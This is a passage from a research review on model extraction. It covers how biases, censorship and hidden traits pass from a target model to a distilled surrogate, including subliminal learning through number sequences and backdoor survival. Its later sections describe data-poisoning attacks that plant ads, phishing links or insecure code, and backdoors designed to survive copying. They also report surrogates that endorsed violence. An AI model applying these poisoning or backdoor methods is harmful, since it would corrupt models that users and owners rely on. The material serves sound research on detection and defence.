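The evidence that a surrogate can be fairer than its target is weaker. The surrogate was fairer by DPD in all four cases, but by EOD only when the posts were grouped by gender. The target for shapes made no mistakes, so its DPD of 3.64 reflects the make-up of the test data. The surrogate could get below that figure only by making errors, and it got about 7% of the shapes wrong. The improvement did not continue at temperatures of 20 and above, because the target's probabilities were almost uniform by then.

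The same study shows that imitation redistributes errors across classes with little change in overall accuracy. The researchers trained each model five times and tested whether its relative accuracy on each class had changed. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of objects and animals, a surrogate trained at temperature T = 2 differed significantly from the control on 77 classes and from the target on 314. At T = 10, it differed from the control on 408 and from the target on 86. The test would flag about 50 classes by chance, so the low-temperature surrogate was close to the control and the high-temperature surrogate was close to the target. Even at T = 10, overall accuracy was only about two percentage points above the control's.

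### Training on text from a biased model

With language models, the surrogate usually learns from generated text instead of probabilities. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 3,600 professional biographies, and varied the share written by a language model from none to half. One prompt for the generated biographies was neutral, and the others introduced gender bias in various ways. The researchers asked the fine-tuned model to identify people's professions, recommend salaries and choose whom to hire.

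Accuracy rose on men's biographies and fell on women's, whatever the type of bias and the share of generated text. Recommended salaries rose for both, but more for men. For hiring, the neutral prompt produced the largest disparities, although the model had written more biographies of women than of men for most professions. Counting how often each group appears in the generated text would therefore not have revealed the problem. When the researchers repeated the process over several rounds, recommended salaries kept rising for men but fell for women, and accuracy eventually declined for everyone.

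The direction of the effect depended on the model. In a larger test with GPT-4o-mini and 89,600 biographies, replacing half of the real biographies with generated text lowered the recommended salaries for men and raised them for women. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's earlier fairness training had made it favour women, and that the generated text reinforced this.

These experiments mainly used text that the model had generated itself, so there was no separate target. They show that a model's own text can strengthen its existing leanings, but in extraction the target and the surrogate's base model may lean in different directions. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) compares data from different model families, using biases that the researchers planted. For a surrogate built on OLMo-2-7B, text from another OLMo model raised the average bias score by 13.54, while text from a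 Llama model lowered it by 2.69. Text from an untampered model consistently reduced bias.

### Chinese censorship

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 refuses many questions about Chinese politics or answers them with official slogans. DeepSeek also released six smaller surrogates, made by training Qwen and Llama base models on about 800,000 samples from R1. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (*R1dacted*, 2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors and that three other models did not flag as unsafe. The six surrogates censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them.

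However, a few examples can be enough to pass on censorship. The same researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples, plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten such answers, the surrogate gave censored answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 the figure rose to 95.5%. It also began to censor other Chinese topics, while its scores on mathematics and science tests changed little. The official surrogates escaped this censorship most likely because their training data contained very few censored answers.

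CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models and sells customised ones, tested whether censorship would pass through data on an unrelated subject. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the experiment in a forum post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* (2026). The target was DeepSeek V4 Flash, the surrogate started from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and the training tasks came from finance. According to the company's write-up, none of the training material covered subjects sensitive in China. The dataset was small, with 220 prompts and a few hundred training examples.

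CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question on a Chinese subject and one on a comparable subject elsewhere. For example, the Great Leap Forward is paired with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. The pairs separate reluctance to discuss China from reluctance to discuss sensitive subjects in general. Four language models from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 human ratings. On the core political pairs, the gap between the target's answers about China and its other answers was 45.45 points, about seven standard deviations from chance. Every surrogate's gap stayed within 1 point of its base model's, a change of at most about 2% of the target's gap.

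The news outlet Semafor, which first reported the study in July 2026, gave the example of a question about detention camps for Uyghurs. The DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that the camps existed, while the surrogate described evidence of "internment-type facilities".

Gorlla says that learning from DeepSeek worked well for finance. But his score for the 120-billion-parameter model, 83.61% on a test of financial reasoning, is for the version CTGT released, which learned from its own outputs. The post therefore does not show how much skill came from DeepSeek, and a surrogate that learned little from its target would have had little chance to pick up the target's slant.

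Several readers objected that the result was obvious, since finance answers contain no politics to copy. Gorlla replied that most companies distil models for narrow tasks like this one, and that the experiment aimed to test whether an unrelated trait would also transfer. It answers that question for one pair of models and one small set of finance data, but not for cases where the copier asks about many subjects, the questions include politics, or the surrogate starts from a Chinese base model. CTGT has a commercial interest in reassuring customers about distilled models, although it told Semafor that the models it sells do not use Chinese ones. It has published the prompts, scoring rules and code, so others can check the result.

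An experiment with broader data gave the opposite result. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026), Arthur Conmy collected answers from Qwen3.5-9B to 20,000 varied prompts and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on them. Conmy then asked the models 90 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs and measured how many documented facts each one denied. Qwen, the target, denied about 44%, and Llama before fine-tuning denied about 1%. The surrogate denied about 35%, even after Conmy removed the only four training examples that a classifier marked as sensitive in China. Adding 660 questions about China to the training data raised the rate to 48% with Qwen's answers and lowered it to about 5% with answers from Gemma 3, a more honest model.

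Conmy's control leaves some doubt about where the denials came from. The untrained Llama model had not yet learned to answer questions as an assistant, so the comparison mixes the effect of Qwen's answers with the effect of becoming an assistant. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, show that this second effect can be large. An early version of OLMo 3 that they fine-tuned only on coding problems developed a liberal lean and gave more China-friendly answers. Their best guess is that the model already had these tendencies and that almost any training as an assistant brings them out. This probably does not explain all of Conmy's result, since changing who answered the 660 questions moved the rate from 48% to 5%. A fairer control would be a Llama model trained on an honest model's answers to the same 20,000 prompts.

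The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. CTGT used a few hundred finance examples and a large model that already had an established pattern of answers to political questions. Conmy used far more data on far more subjects, and a small base model that had no established behavior as an assistant.

### What decides whether a bias passes on

A surrogate is most likely to copy a bias when the target's answers express it and the surrogate has no strong opposing tendency. The Taiwan experiment is the clearest case, because 30 examples were enough to transfer the bias. The geometric account explains the less obvious case of the face classifier, where no single answer was biased but the probabilities together determined where the boundary fell. That account relies on probabilities or scores, so it applies much less directly to a language model that returns only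 text.

Surrogates amplify bias for a different reason. A small surrogate trained on limited data learns the target's common patterns first and the exceptions poorly, so it performs worse for groups that depend on the exceptions. This explains why Cheng and colleagues found surrogates with wider gaps than their targets, and why a copier can reintroduce a bias that the target's owner had removed. Repeated training on generated text can also amplify a bias, as in the salary experiment, because each round starts with the bias from the previous one.

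Imitation reduces bias when the target is fairer than the surrogate would otherwise have been. The results on temperature and the fall in denials after Conmy added Gemma's answers both fit this explanation. Someone who extracts a carefully corrected model gets part of the correction, even without intending to.

Traits are lost when the queries rarely elicit them. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, point out that the training data capture only part of a target's behaviour and give little guidance on rare situations. They worry about losing good traits, such as truthfulness, but the argument also applies to R1's censorship. The kind of trait may also matter. When Rosser and Lee removed the training examples that seemed most responsible for a behaviour, refusals became rarer, but most other behaviours declined no more than when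 they removed examples at random. An outright refusal may thus need examples in the training data, while a general slant can appear without them. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) reports similar trouble filtering out other traits, including negative emotion.

CTGT plans to repeat its test with a Chinese target and a Qwen base model. Conmy avoided that combination for this trait because the Qwen base model censored some Chinese subjects before any imitation. The new test will therefore have to measure how much the surrogate's score changes from the base model's.

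## Can a surrogate acquire traits that its training data never show?

Conmy's Llama surrogate denied documented facts about China after training on answers that almost never mentioned China. But those answers covered many subjects, so some may have hinted at the target's outlook. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, tried to rule out such hints by training surrogates only on lists of numbers. The surrogates still came to share the target's favourite animal and, in another experiment, its readiness to recommend crime and violence.

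In subliminal learning, a surrogate acquires a trait of the target from data that have no meaningful connection to the trait. The effect is strongest when both models start from the same base model. Most people who copy a commercial model don't have its base, so how much subliminal learning matters for extraction depends on how much of it occurs between models with different bases.

### Learning to like owls from numbers

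Cloud and colleagues made a target by giving GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) stating that it loved owls. They asked it to continue short sequences of numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything besides numbers or broke the requested format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the owl instructions, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.

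Before this training, the model named the owl in 12% of its answers to 50 versions of a question about its favourite animal. Afterwards, it named the owl in more than 60%. The same happened with the other nine animals and trees, to varying degrees. Numbers from a model with no special instructions did not have this effect, and neither did numbers from targets that preferred a different animal or tree. The preference therefore came from the particular target, not from training on numbers in general.

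Harmful behaviour passed on in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which earlier work had shown to make a model misaligned well beyond programming. They collected numbers from this target and removed any answer containing any of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Then they asked the surrogate eight neutral questions, for example what it would do as ruler of the world. A language model judged almost 10% of the answers misaligned. The rate was 0% for the original GPT-4.1 and below 1% for surrogates of two harmless targets, one fine-tuned on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

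A more realistic version used step-by-step solutions to school maths problems. The filter removed 56% of the misaligned target's output, including all solutions with wrong answers and any that a language model flagged as even slightly suspect. The surrogate trained on the rest gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, again compared with less than 1% for the controls. Some of its answers recommended murder or endorsed eliminating humanity.

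Two tests suggest that the numbers do not contain references to owls that the filter missed. A model should be able to read such references, but its preferences did not change when the researchers put the same examples into its prompt instead of training on them. A language model that tried to identify the trait from the data also did no better than chance.

The numbers also had little effect on other models. Cloud and colleagues tested every pairing of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o, using only animals that both models in a pair could learn from their own numbers. Among the pairs of different models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o learned from each other. According to an OpenAI developer, these two share an initialisation, the set of weights from which training starts, while the mini and nano models do not. Preferences did not pass reliably between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B either.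 Even a shared base did not guarantee transfer, since Qwen learned a few animals well from its own numbers, such as the cat and the penguin, but most others weakly or not at all.

### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues prove that one small training step almost inevitably moves a surrogate towards the target if both had the same initial parameters. The proof for squared error is a few lines long.

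Let θ stand for all of a model's weights. Both models start at θ₀, and learning the trait moves the target by a small amount d, to θ₀ + d. For a given query, let J be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes per unit change in each weight. The target's output then differs from the starting model's output by about Jd. The surrogate is still at θ₀, so it misses the target's output by that amount, and its loss is ½|Jd|². The gradient of the loss with respect to the surrogate's weights is −JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. A step of gradient descent with learning rate α therefore moves the surrogate by

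s = αJᵀJd.

The inner product of this step with d is positive if the surrogate moves partly in the target's direction and negative if it moves away:

d · s = α dᵀJᵀJd = α|Jd|².

A squared length is never negative, so the step cannot move the surrogate away from the target's change, whatever the query is about. With many queries, the result is an average of such terms, so it cannot be negative either.

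Suppose the target acquired its preference for owls by taking one small step down a loss R that is low for models with that preference, so that d = −ε∇R for some small ε. For a small enough α, the surrogate's step s changes R by about ∇R · s = −(α/ε)|Jd|². Unless Jd is zero, R falls and the surrogate's preference for owls grows, although its own training never involved R.

Suppose a model has one output and two weights, with J = [1, 2] and d = (0.1, 0), meaning that learning the trait raised the target's first weight by 0.1 and left the second unchanged. Then Jd = 0.1 and JᵀJd = (0.1, 0.2). The inner product of JᵀJd with d is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.01, which equals the square of Jd, as expected.

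With α = 0.2, the surrogate moves by (0.02, 0.04). Its output rises by 0.02 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.1, so it now matches the target exactly on this query. But its first weight has changed by only a fifth as much as the target's, and its second weight has also changed, while the target's did not. If the first weight controls the preference for owls, the surrogate has acquired a fifth of that preference by matching the target's numbers.

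Other queries can supply the rest of the target's weight change. If a second query has J = [1, −1], the only weight change that matches the target on both queries is the target's own change, (0.1, 0). But if learning the trait had changed the target's weights by (0.2, −0.1), Jd would be zero for the first query, and training on that query would transfer nothing to the surrogate.

The theorem does not establish how large the effect is. It covers one small training step on the target's exact outputs, whereas the surrogates in the experiments took many steps and trained only on sampled text that passed the filter. The target may also have moved too far for Jd to describe the change in its outputs accurately.

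The guarantee no longer holds if the two models start from different base models. The surrogate's initial error is then mostly the difference between those base models, which is unrelated to the trait. The direction d may also have no meaning in the surrogate, because the same weight can serve different functions in two networks.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, extend the calculation to many steps in a simplified setting. In their experiments, the trait is a single vector added to the target's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. The surrogate is the same model with all its weights frozen, and it learns only a vector of its own. By their approximation, after k steps with learning rate η, the surrogate has acquired a share 1 − (1 − ηλ)^k of the target's vector in a given direction, where λ measures how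 strongly that direction affects the numbers the model writes. As with income and postcode in the lending example, the surrogate learns the most influential directions first. A Qwen surrogate trained for 10,000 steps on 500 number sequences, using the target's full probabilities, recovered 99% of the vector in the most influential directions and 77% in the least influential.

When the surrogate saw only the numbers, it fell well short of this even with tens of thousands of sequences. Each number is a random draw from the target's probabilities, and the long training that recovers the less influential directions also fits the randomness. If training continues to the end, the same equations give an error variance of about 1/(λN) in each direction, where N is the number of sampled tokens (words or pieces of words). Directions with a small λ therefore need the most data. New answers to the same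 prompts helped as much as answers to new prompts, which suggests that extra data helps mainly by averaging out the noise.

### Is it an artefact of the training method?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank of the correction limits how many independent directions it can use. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8, and the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. The effect weakened at lower and higher ranks, and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights.

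They also found that the surrogate may show the trait only under the system prompt used in its training. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned wolves after training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving Qwen target. The Qwen and ChatGPT prompts each gave the model's name and maker and described it as a helpful assistant.

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with empty prompt |
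|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 19.9 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 95.7 | 13.0 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 18.8 | 16.0 |

The test prompt itself changes how often a model mentions wolves, so the fair comparison is within each column. The figure in every column is highest where the two prompts match, although the difference is small for the empty prompt. Nief and colleagues then switched off the learned correction everywhere except at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and most of the effect remained. The surrogate had apparently learned to associate the trait with a word that appeared in every training example.

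LoRA is not strictly necessary, however. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. With AdamW, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, nothing passed on at any of eight learning rates, which agrees with Nief and colleagues' findings. With plain gradient descent, preferences for dogs and lions did pass on, though less strongly than with LoRA.

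But the surrogates that acquired the preference also became much worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss 1 to 4 units higher per token. Since the loss is a natural logarithm, they gave the correct next token roughly 3 to 55 times less probability on average. Few copiers would want such a model. Tang and colleagues also cite other experiments in which full fine-tuning passed on a preference, but only with far more than 10,000 examples. LoRA therefore seems to make the effect much easier to produce, but not to cause it. This still matters to copiers because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply.

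### Does it need the same base model?

Tang and colleagues also tested whether preferences can pass between different base models. They used small models whose training histories were known, so they could vary the initial weights, the training data and its order, and the models' size and architecture. They measured the probability a model assigned to the target's favourite animal as the next word after phrases such as "My favorite animal is the".

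For each pair of base models, they trained hundreds of surrogates with different targets and training settings. For each setting, they also trained a control on numbers from the target's base model, which had not learned the preference. They then counted the surrogates that gave the animal a higher probability than every control for that pair did, which is a stricter test than comparing each surrogate only with its own control.

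Some surrogates will pass by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers repeated the count 20,000 times, each time treating one randomly chosen run from each group with the same settings as the control. For pairs with different architectures, the real count was 774, while the random counts exceeded 229 only 5% of the time. The effect size is the median gain among the surrogates that passed, where the gain is the surrogate's probability minus that of the control with the same settings.

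| Base models of target and surrogate | Surrogates that beat every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

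Traits can therefore transfer without a shared starting point, but the effect is usually small. The medians understate the difference because they exclude surrogates that failed the test, which made up 86% of those with a different architecture and 3% of those with the same model. Some gains were large even without a shared starting point, including one of 61.1 points between models with different initial weights and data order. In the OLMo family, sharing initial weights but not training data gave no detectable advantage over sharing neither.

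These results are compatible with the failures that Cloud and colleagues reported. They tested each pair of different GPT models with five training runs, so a 2.5-point gain that appears in one run out of seven would be easy to miss. The two studies also used very different models. Pythia and OLMo were not trained as assistants, and many of the largest gains between different Pythia models appeared only after long training that damaged the surrogate's language ability.

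How readily a model passes on a preference does not predict how readily it acquires one. In experiments where the surrogate learned from the target's probabilities, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. Tang and colleagues found similar differences between early and late stages of the same model's pretraining. A model that fails to acquire a preference from one target, or even from a copy of itself, may therefore still acquire one from another.

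### What carries the trait?

In many cases the trait seems to pass as a single direction in the model's activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured the average shift that a system prompt such as "You love cats" causes in the target's activations. Adding this shift, called a steering vector, to an ordinary model's activations makes that model act as if it had the prompt. Training on the target's numbers shifted the surrogate's activations in a similar direction. Training on ordinary numbers produced a shift that had almost no similarity to the steering vector.

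Interventions suggest that these directions play a causal role. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the target while it wrote the numbers, the surrogate acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained surrogate removed more than half of the trait.

This account explains how numbers can transmit a liking for cats. Adding the cat vector makes talk of cats more likely, which would make sense in any model, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model tends to produce, and this side effect is specific to the model. Learning the vector can help a surrogate with the same base predict the target's numbers, and the surrogate then acquires the liking for cats too. In a different model, the cat vector has different side effects. Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors usually helped a model predict its own numbers, while OLMo's vectors made OLMo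 worse at predicting Qwen's.

Tang and colleagues' results cast doubt on two parts of the account. Blank and colleagues concluded that language models need an adaptive optimiser such as Adam to learn subliminally, but Tang and colleagues got at least as much transfer from plain gradient descent with LoRA by using a learning rate several hundred times higher. Blank and colleagues also found that the traits most likely to transfer were those whose vectors steered the model best. In Pythia, that relationship disappeared once Tang and colleagues controlled for the strength of the preference in the target.

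Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute the account more directly. They found the expected vector in surrogates when they had steered the target with a vector, but not when they had given the target a system prompt, even though the surrogates acquired the preference in both cases. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe looked for one derived from requests to talk about an animal, while Blank and colleagues used the shift caused by the trait prompt itself. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to learn a steering vector directly from the prompted target's numbers.

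Hadley and Gultepe's other experiment supports the idea of accidental side effects. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as the starting point for both target and surrogate. The change in preference was 1.9 times as large as without noise in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. The noise should have made the change smaller if meaningful associations carried the trait, as when a cat lover writes more nines because cats have nine lives. Random links between animals and numbers can evidently carry a preference when both models share them. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove such links are the only carrier in an ordinary model.

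How much of the signal lies in the frequency of particular numbers, as opposed to their order, varies between models. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. Tang and colleagues replaced the target's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the frequencies with which the target used them, and calculated the share of the effect that survived:

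(p_synthetic − p_control)/(p_real − p_control),

where each p is the probability that the resulting surrogate gives to the animal. For dogs in Pythia-160M, the three probabilities were 0.459 for the synthetic numbers, 0.730 for the real ones and 0.011 for the control, so 62% survived. Across four animals and three versions of Pythia, the ratio ranged from 40% to 92%, and in four OLMo models it was only 5% to 36%. The Pythia ratios flatter the synthetic data, because the real answers contained little more than one number each and the synthetic ones about ten. With a single number in each synthetic answer, the figure for dogs fell from 62% to 29%.

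A single example contributes very little, whatever the carrier is. Liu, Dong and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, 2026) scored each of the target's answers by how much more probable it was under the trait prompt than under neutral prompts. The score barely predicted the effect of one training step on one example, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. They also sorted the examples into ten groups by score and trained a surrogate on each group for 200 steps. A group's average score correlated with the surrogate's movement towards the trait at 0.77 to 0.85. Deleting a few suspicious examples is therefore unlikely to stop the effect. Penalising movement in the trait's direction during training worked better, cutting malicious answers in one experiment from 29.55% to 6.45%, but this method requires knowing in advance which trait to look for.

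### What this means for extraction

Someone who extracts GPT-5 or Claude has to start from a different base model, so traits with no trace in the collected answers should pass on weakly or not at all. Consistent with this, DeepSeek's censorship did not reach CTGT's GPT-OSS surrogate through finance data. The risk is much higher when the target is a fine-tuned version of a public model. A copier who starts from the same public model, knowingly or by chance, recreates the conditions of the owl experiment. Ten thousand harmless answers could then be enough to pass on a trait that the target's owner never noticed or that an attacker planted.

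A copier who sees only the target's text is in the hard-label setting, which Chen and colleagues found to need far more data. Traits pass between different models more easily when the copier also sees the target's probabilities. Tang and colleagues had surrogates write their own text, removed passages that mentioned animals, and trained the surrogates on the target's probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed on in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including Qwen2.5 with Qwen3.

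However, the filter had cleaned the text but not those probabilities. The biased target often ranked "bear" among the likely next words even where the text had nothing to do with animals. In a version that used only the target's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss eliminated almost all of the transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. Much of the transfer was therefore ordinary imitation.

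Ordinary-looking text can also transmit attitudes between model families. The forum post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes using such text to pass on positive feelings about subjects including Catholicism, New York City and Stalin. Prose can carry far more faint cues that have the same meaning across models, such as a choice of adjective or example, than a list of numbers can. Conmy's result may have a similar explanation. Whether the cues have the same meaning across models hardly matters to someone copying a model, because reading through the data would not reveal the problem either way.

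Extraction might also make a surrogate more receptive to later subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues tested subliminal learning with a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The target learned to read digits using only the digit outputs. A surrogate with the same initial weights then learned to match only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. Afterwards, the surrogate could read digits with high accuracy, although it had never trained on a digit or a label.

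A surrogate with different initial weights could not learn to read this way. But it partly succeeded if the researchers first trained it to match the extra outputs that the target had produced before learning to read, even when the two networks had different architectures. With only three extra outputs, the surrogate's accuracy levelled off at about 37%, compared with 10% for guessing.

A copier cannot reproduce this exactly, because the target already has its traits when the copier first queries it. Repeated extraction comes closer. Suppose a company copies one version of a service and later trains the copy on harmless answers from an updated version. Because the copy already behaves like the old version, it might pick up traits that the owner introduced in the update, even if none of the new answers express them. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect of prior matching only in the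 digit network. It may be much weaker in large models, which often match their targets less closely.

Inspecting the data is unreliable, so a copier has to test the surrogate itself, and the result can depend on the prompt. In the wolf experiment, a test that used only the Qwen prompt would have missed the trait in the surrogate trained under the ChatGPT prompt.

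## Do planted flaws and private data survive extraction?

An attacker who tampers with a target's training data may also affect surrogates copied from that target. The attacker might train the target to advertise a product, or plant a backdoor that activates only when a trigger appears in the input. The target may also hold private information, because models memorise parts of the records they train on. The owner may not know about any of this. Because the copier sees only the target's answers, a surrogate can learn a hidden flaw from the target only if those answers carry some trace of it.

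### Poisoned content

Planted content passes to a copy most easily when the target produces it in ordinary use, because the copier then collects it with everything else. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, tested how little poisoned data this takes. In their scenario, the attacker writes a few of the target's training examples, perhaps as a contractor, and controls nothing else about either model. Each poisoned example was a competent answer that also advertised a fictitious company called Gibble.

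The target was Gemma2-9B, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. The surrogate was a smaller model, Gemma2-2B, trained on the target's written answers to 5,000 queries from ten other tasks. In the targeted attack, 25 poisoned examples (0.25% of the data) advertised Gibble in summaries of product reviews. After training, the target advertised it in 69.4% of its product review summaries, and the surrogate in 76.9%. Neither model advertised on other tasks, including summaries of film reviews. The untargeted attack spread 50 poisoned examples (0.5%) across the surrogate's tasks to make the surrogate advertise as widely as possible. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained an advertisement.

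| Target | Surrogate | Targeted attack, product reviews: target | Surrogate | Untargeted attack, unseen tasks: target | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | Gemma2-2B | 69.4 | 76.9 | 5.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2-14B | Qwen2-7B | 93.2 | 95.6 | 1.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-14B | Gemma2-2B | 93.2 | 97.2 | 1.6 | 46.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | Qwen2-7B | 55.6 | 74.6 | 4.4 | 44.8 |

On unseen tasks, the surrogates advertised 6 to 29 times as often as their targets, though the largest ratios are in large part due to those targets rarely advertising on these tasks. On the targeted task, the surrogates advertised modestly more often than their targets. In the first pair, averaged over three runs, the difference was no larger than the variation between runs, but the surrogate advertised more often in all four pairs.

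Chaudhari and colleagues argue that the surrogate learns to advertise generally because the advertisements appear in many different tasks. The proportions support this. Poison made up 0.5% of the target's training examples, but the target advertised in about 69% of its answers on the surrogate's tasks, so roughly 3,500 of the surrogate's 5,000 examples contained an advertisement. The target had also trained on thousands of clean examples from its 20 tasks, which taught it where not to advertise, and the surrogate saw none of those. In the targeted attack, nine of the surrogate's ten tasks had clean answers, and the advertising stayed within the tenth. The researchers did not test the explanation directly, for example by adding clean tasks to the surrogate's data in the untargeted attack.

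The attack also worked when the target and surrogate had different base models. With a Gemma target and a Qwen surrogate, several other planted behaviours were also more common in the surrogate. Unprompted suggestions of meat dishes in recipe summaries rose from 46.8% in the target to 72.4% in the surrogate, phishing links in review summaries from 82.8% to 92.2%, and insecure password code from 75.8% to 88.5%. The copier did not need the target's probabilities. Training on them raised the advertising rate by about 4 points on the targeted task and lowered it slightly on unseen tasks.

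None of the filters that Chaudhari and colleagues tried would have kept the poison out of the target's training data. A perplexity filter discards text that a language model rates as improbable, but the poisoned answers averaged a lower perplexity than the clean ones (7.8 against 14.1). A toxicity detector gave both kinds of answer a score of zero, and two detectors of prejudice against social groups did not single out the poisoned ones. Another language model rated the answers for bias from 1 to 10, and the poisoned and clean ratings looked the same. The poisoned models also kept their scores on a standard knowledge test. A copier may have a better chance of noticing the poison, because the same company name or link appears in most of the answers. A planted slant with no fixed wording, such as setting children's poems in the United States, would be harder to spot.

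### Bias in text that never mentions the group

Social bias can spread through stories and code that say nothing about the people concerned. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, the researchers weakened a model's safety training, told it in a system prompt that a stereotype was true, and had it write stories and code. They discarded every text that referred to the group, even indirectly, and fine-tuned untampered models on the rest. Then they asked those models questions that gave too little information for an answer, such as who had probably committed a crime. The right answer was always "unknown". The bias score is

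100 × (share of wrong answers) × (lean of the answers towards the stereotype).

A model that guesses on 40% of the questions, with a lean of 0.5, scores 20.

Training on stories from a model of the same family raised the average bias score by 25.2 points for Llama, 19.5 for Mistral and 16.4 for OLMo. Training on code raised it by 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points, respectively. Most of these figures use the highest score at any stage of training, so they overstate the attack's effect. Maths solutions had no meaningful effect, perhaps because there is little freedom in how they are written. The bias was also specific to the targeted group. When the stereotype was that Muslims are dangerous, Llama's score for Muslims rose by 31.7 points, while its scores for other religions fell by 3.0 on average.

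As with subliminal learning, the effect was much weaker between model families. Mistral's average score rose by 6.6 points when Llama had written the text, compared with 19.3 points when a Mistral model had written it.

The researchers also tried to detect the contaminated text. Their test checks whether a prompt stating the stereotype makes the collected texts more probable than prompts with neutral sentences of the same form do. The tester has to know in advance which stereotype to look for. The test flagged 15 of 24 biased data sets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six sets with the religious stereotype but only one of six with the gender stereotype.

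### Why an ordinary backdoor should disappear

The target's everyday answers contain Gibble's advertisements, but they do not show a backdoor. Suppose a share q of the copier's queries contains the trigger. The imitation loss is then

(1 − q) × (average loss on ordinary queries) + q × (average loss on triggered queries).

If q is zero, the second term vanishes, and training does not directly control how the surrogate responds to the trigger. Similarly, in the lending example, queries from outside the postcode revealed nothing about the postcode penalty.

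Experiments mostly agree. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took as targets six Llama 2 models with known backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. They trained clean Llama 2 surrogates to match the targets' probabilities on a public set of instructions. The triggers succeeded in 10% to 93% of trials on the targets but in less than 6% on the surrogates, at most 3 percentage points above the rate without a trigger. The trigger words were rare or absent in the instructions, because attackers choose rare words to avoid setting off the backdoor by accident.

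The contrast is sharper for images. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, planted four well-known kinds of backdoor in a ResNet-50 network that classifies photographs. Each succeeded on at least 97% of triggered images. In a smaller network trained on the ResNet-50's answers to clean photographs, each succeeded on less than 1%.

### Backdoors built to survive

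An attacker who expects a model to be copied can design its backdoor to survive the copying. In 2021 Ge, Wang and colleagues trained surrogates to stand in for the copy and adjusted an image trigger until it worked on those too. According to De Muri and colleagues, this required the attacker to know the exact data that the copier would use, and a 2024 attack on text classifiers made a similar assumption. *BackWeak* (2025) reports that backdoors with faint triggers pass on reliably without the use of stand-ins. It also argues that many earlier triggers acted more like strong adversarial examples than true backdoors. Such a trigger could fool a surrogate that had inherited nothing, so a high success rate is convincing evidence of inheritance only if the trigger fails on a surrogate of an untampered model.

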